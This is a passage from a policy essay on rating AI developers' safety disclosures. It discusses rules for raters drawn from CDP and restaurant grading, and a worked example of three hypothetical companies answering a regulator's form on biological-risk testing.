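An outside auditor could check a sample of a company's answers against its test logs and records of decisions. A fixed form should make such audits cheaper, because the auditor knows in advance which records to ask for. It should also make lies easier to prove. If a company falsely answers yes to "Did you test this version before release?", an employee with the logs can show that it lied. A statement that the company "takes a rigorous approach to testing" is much harder to disprove.

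### Rules for raters

Better disclosures would still produce misleading ratings if raters handled them badly. A rater should report how many answers are missing instead of counting them in a score, as CDP now does when a company doesn't respond at all. It should also grade disclosure and practice separately.

CDP combines disclosure and environmental management in one grade for the companies that respond. A D reflects how complete a company's answers are, a C its awareness of environmental problems, a B its management of them and an A best practice. A company has to reach a minimum score at each level before moving up, so one that manages its emissions well but reports on them poorly can still get a D. CDP states that its overall score reflects the quality and maturity of disclosure rather than absolute environmental performance. Separate grades for disclosure and performance would make that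 explanation unnecessary.

Raters should also avoid letting their general opinion of a company affect every grade. Berg and colleagues found that a rater who gave a company a high score in one category tended to give it high scores in the others. This "rater effect" explained 15% of the variation in category scores, after they accounted for which company and which category was being scored. Someone rating AI developers could reduce the effect by grading one question for all companies before moving to the next, and by hiding the companies' names where possible, although an expert may still recognise Anthropic's writing, for example.

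Raters need to publish their reasons and evidence, as SaferAI did for all 780 of its scores, because errors can last for years when nobody checks. In research on restaurant grading, nobody had re-examined Jin and Leslie's finding on illness in the 15 years since it was published. Ho and colleagues found that nearly thirty jurisdictions had adopted restaurant grading in that time, and that people had cited the finding in 61% of the debates they identified. AI ratings are already reaching lawmakers, so mistakes in them could also end up in law.

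Finally, companies should be able to dispute their scores. CDP has a separate team review appeals. The team may re-examine the company's whole response, not just the disputed parts, which probably discourages speculative appeals. However, CDP's *Scores and A Lists* leaves out companies whose appeals are still open. An AI rater would do better to publish the score with the company's objection beside it, so that a company couldn't use an appeal to hide a bad score during the week when journalists were paying attention.

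Raters and regulators will have to revise their questions as models change, but they should keep a core set the same. Keeping twenty questions the same would have made the trend in the transparency index much clearer.

### One form, three companies

Suppose three companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar, have each released a model. Alder publishes detailed system cards. Birch tests its models privately, Cedar doesn't test for biological risks, and neither publishes anything. A rater who works from public documents and scores missing information as zero would give Birch and Cedar the same score.

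Now suppose that a regulator requires all three to fill in a short form about biological risk.

| Question | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Which version of the model does this form cover? | The released version | The released version | The released version |
| 2. Did you test it for help with biological weapons before release? | Yes | Yes | No, because we have no biologists |
| 3. Which test did you use, and in what format? | A standard virology test with 100 questions; select every correct answer | Our own test with 60 questions; select one answer | Not applicable |
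| 4. Did you also test it with safeguards switched off? | Yes | Yes | Not applicable |
| 5. What did the model score, and what did human experts score? | 41% on average over ten runs (likely range 36% to 46%); experts 30% | Withheld as commercially sensitive | Not applicable |
| 6. What score would require extra safeguards, and when did you set it? | 30%, set before testing | 60%, set before testing | We have no limit |
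| 7. Who outside the company checked the result? | A contractor repeated part of the test | A government institute read the logs and confirms that the score was below 60% | Nobody |
| 8. Do staff use a stronger model, and did you test it first? | Yes, but we have not finished testing it | Withheld | Yes, and we did not test it |

A rater can give each company one score for disclosure and another for practice. The disclosure score is the share of the eight questions that the company answered, counting "not applicable" if it follows from an earlier answer. The practice score covers five things a careful company would do: test before release, test without safeguards, set a limit in advance, have an outsider check the result, and test any stronger model before staff use it.

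| Company | Disclosure | Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Alder | 8 of 8 | 4 of 5 |
| Birch | 6 of 8 | 4 or 5 of 5 |
| Cedar | 8 of 8 | 0 of 5 |

The form separates Birch from Cedar, which public documents could not do. Birch has the lowest disclosure score of the three but may have the best practices, depending on its answer to question 8. As in the earlier example of ten indicators, a range is more accurate than a guess. Cedar fully disclosed that it took no precautions against this risk, so averaging its disclosure and practice scores would give it 50%, which is far too high.

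Birch's reason for withholding its score is weak. STREAM allows developers to withhold details that could help someone build a weapon or that would reveal proprietary methods, but a single percentage does neither. The institute's statement still makes Birch's answer much more useful than a blank, because the reader knows that the model stayed under a limit Birch had set in advance. Alder's model went over its limit and beat the experts, so Alder's customers can ask which extra safeguards it added.

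Cedar would have had little reason to fill in the form voluntarily, because until the regulator required it, readers could suppose that Cedar might be like Birch. Cedar might also be tempted to answer yes to question 2, so the form needs penalties for false statements and some chance of an audit.

Readers still couldn't tell which company had released the most dangerous model. Cedar's answers don't show what its model can do, though outsiders could test it themselves. Alder and Birch used different tests, so readers couldn't compare their models even if Birch published its score. Birch's 60% limit is higher than Alder's 30%, but Birch may still be stricter if experts average 80% on its easier format.

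A regulator could require all three companies to use the same test in the same format. Their scores would then be comparable until the questions leaked into training data or the best models began to get nearly everything right. A government institute could delay leaks by keeping the questions secret and running the test itself, but it would still need to write harder questions as models improved.

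Some differences would remain even with a shared test. Alder and Birch both answered yes to question 4, but Alder's testers might have spent six weeks trying to draw out the model's abilities and Birch's only an afternoon. Asking for the number of hours on the form would help, but a skilled team can achieve more in a day than a poor one can in a month. The answers also wouldn't show how either company would behave if a bad result threatened an important launch. Birch has never faced that situation because its model stayed under the limit.
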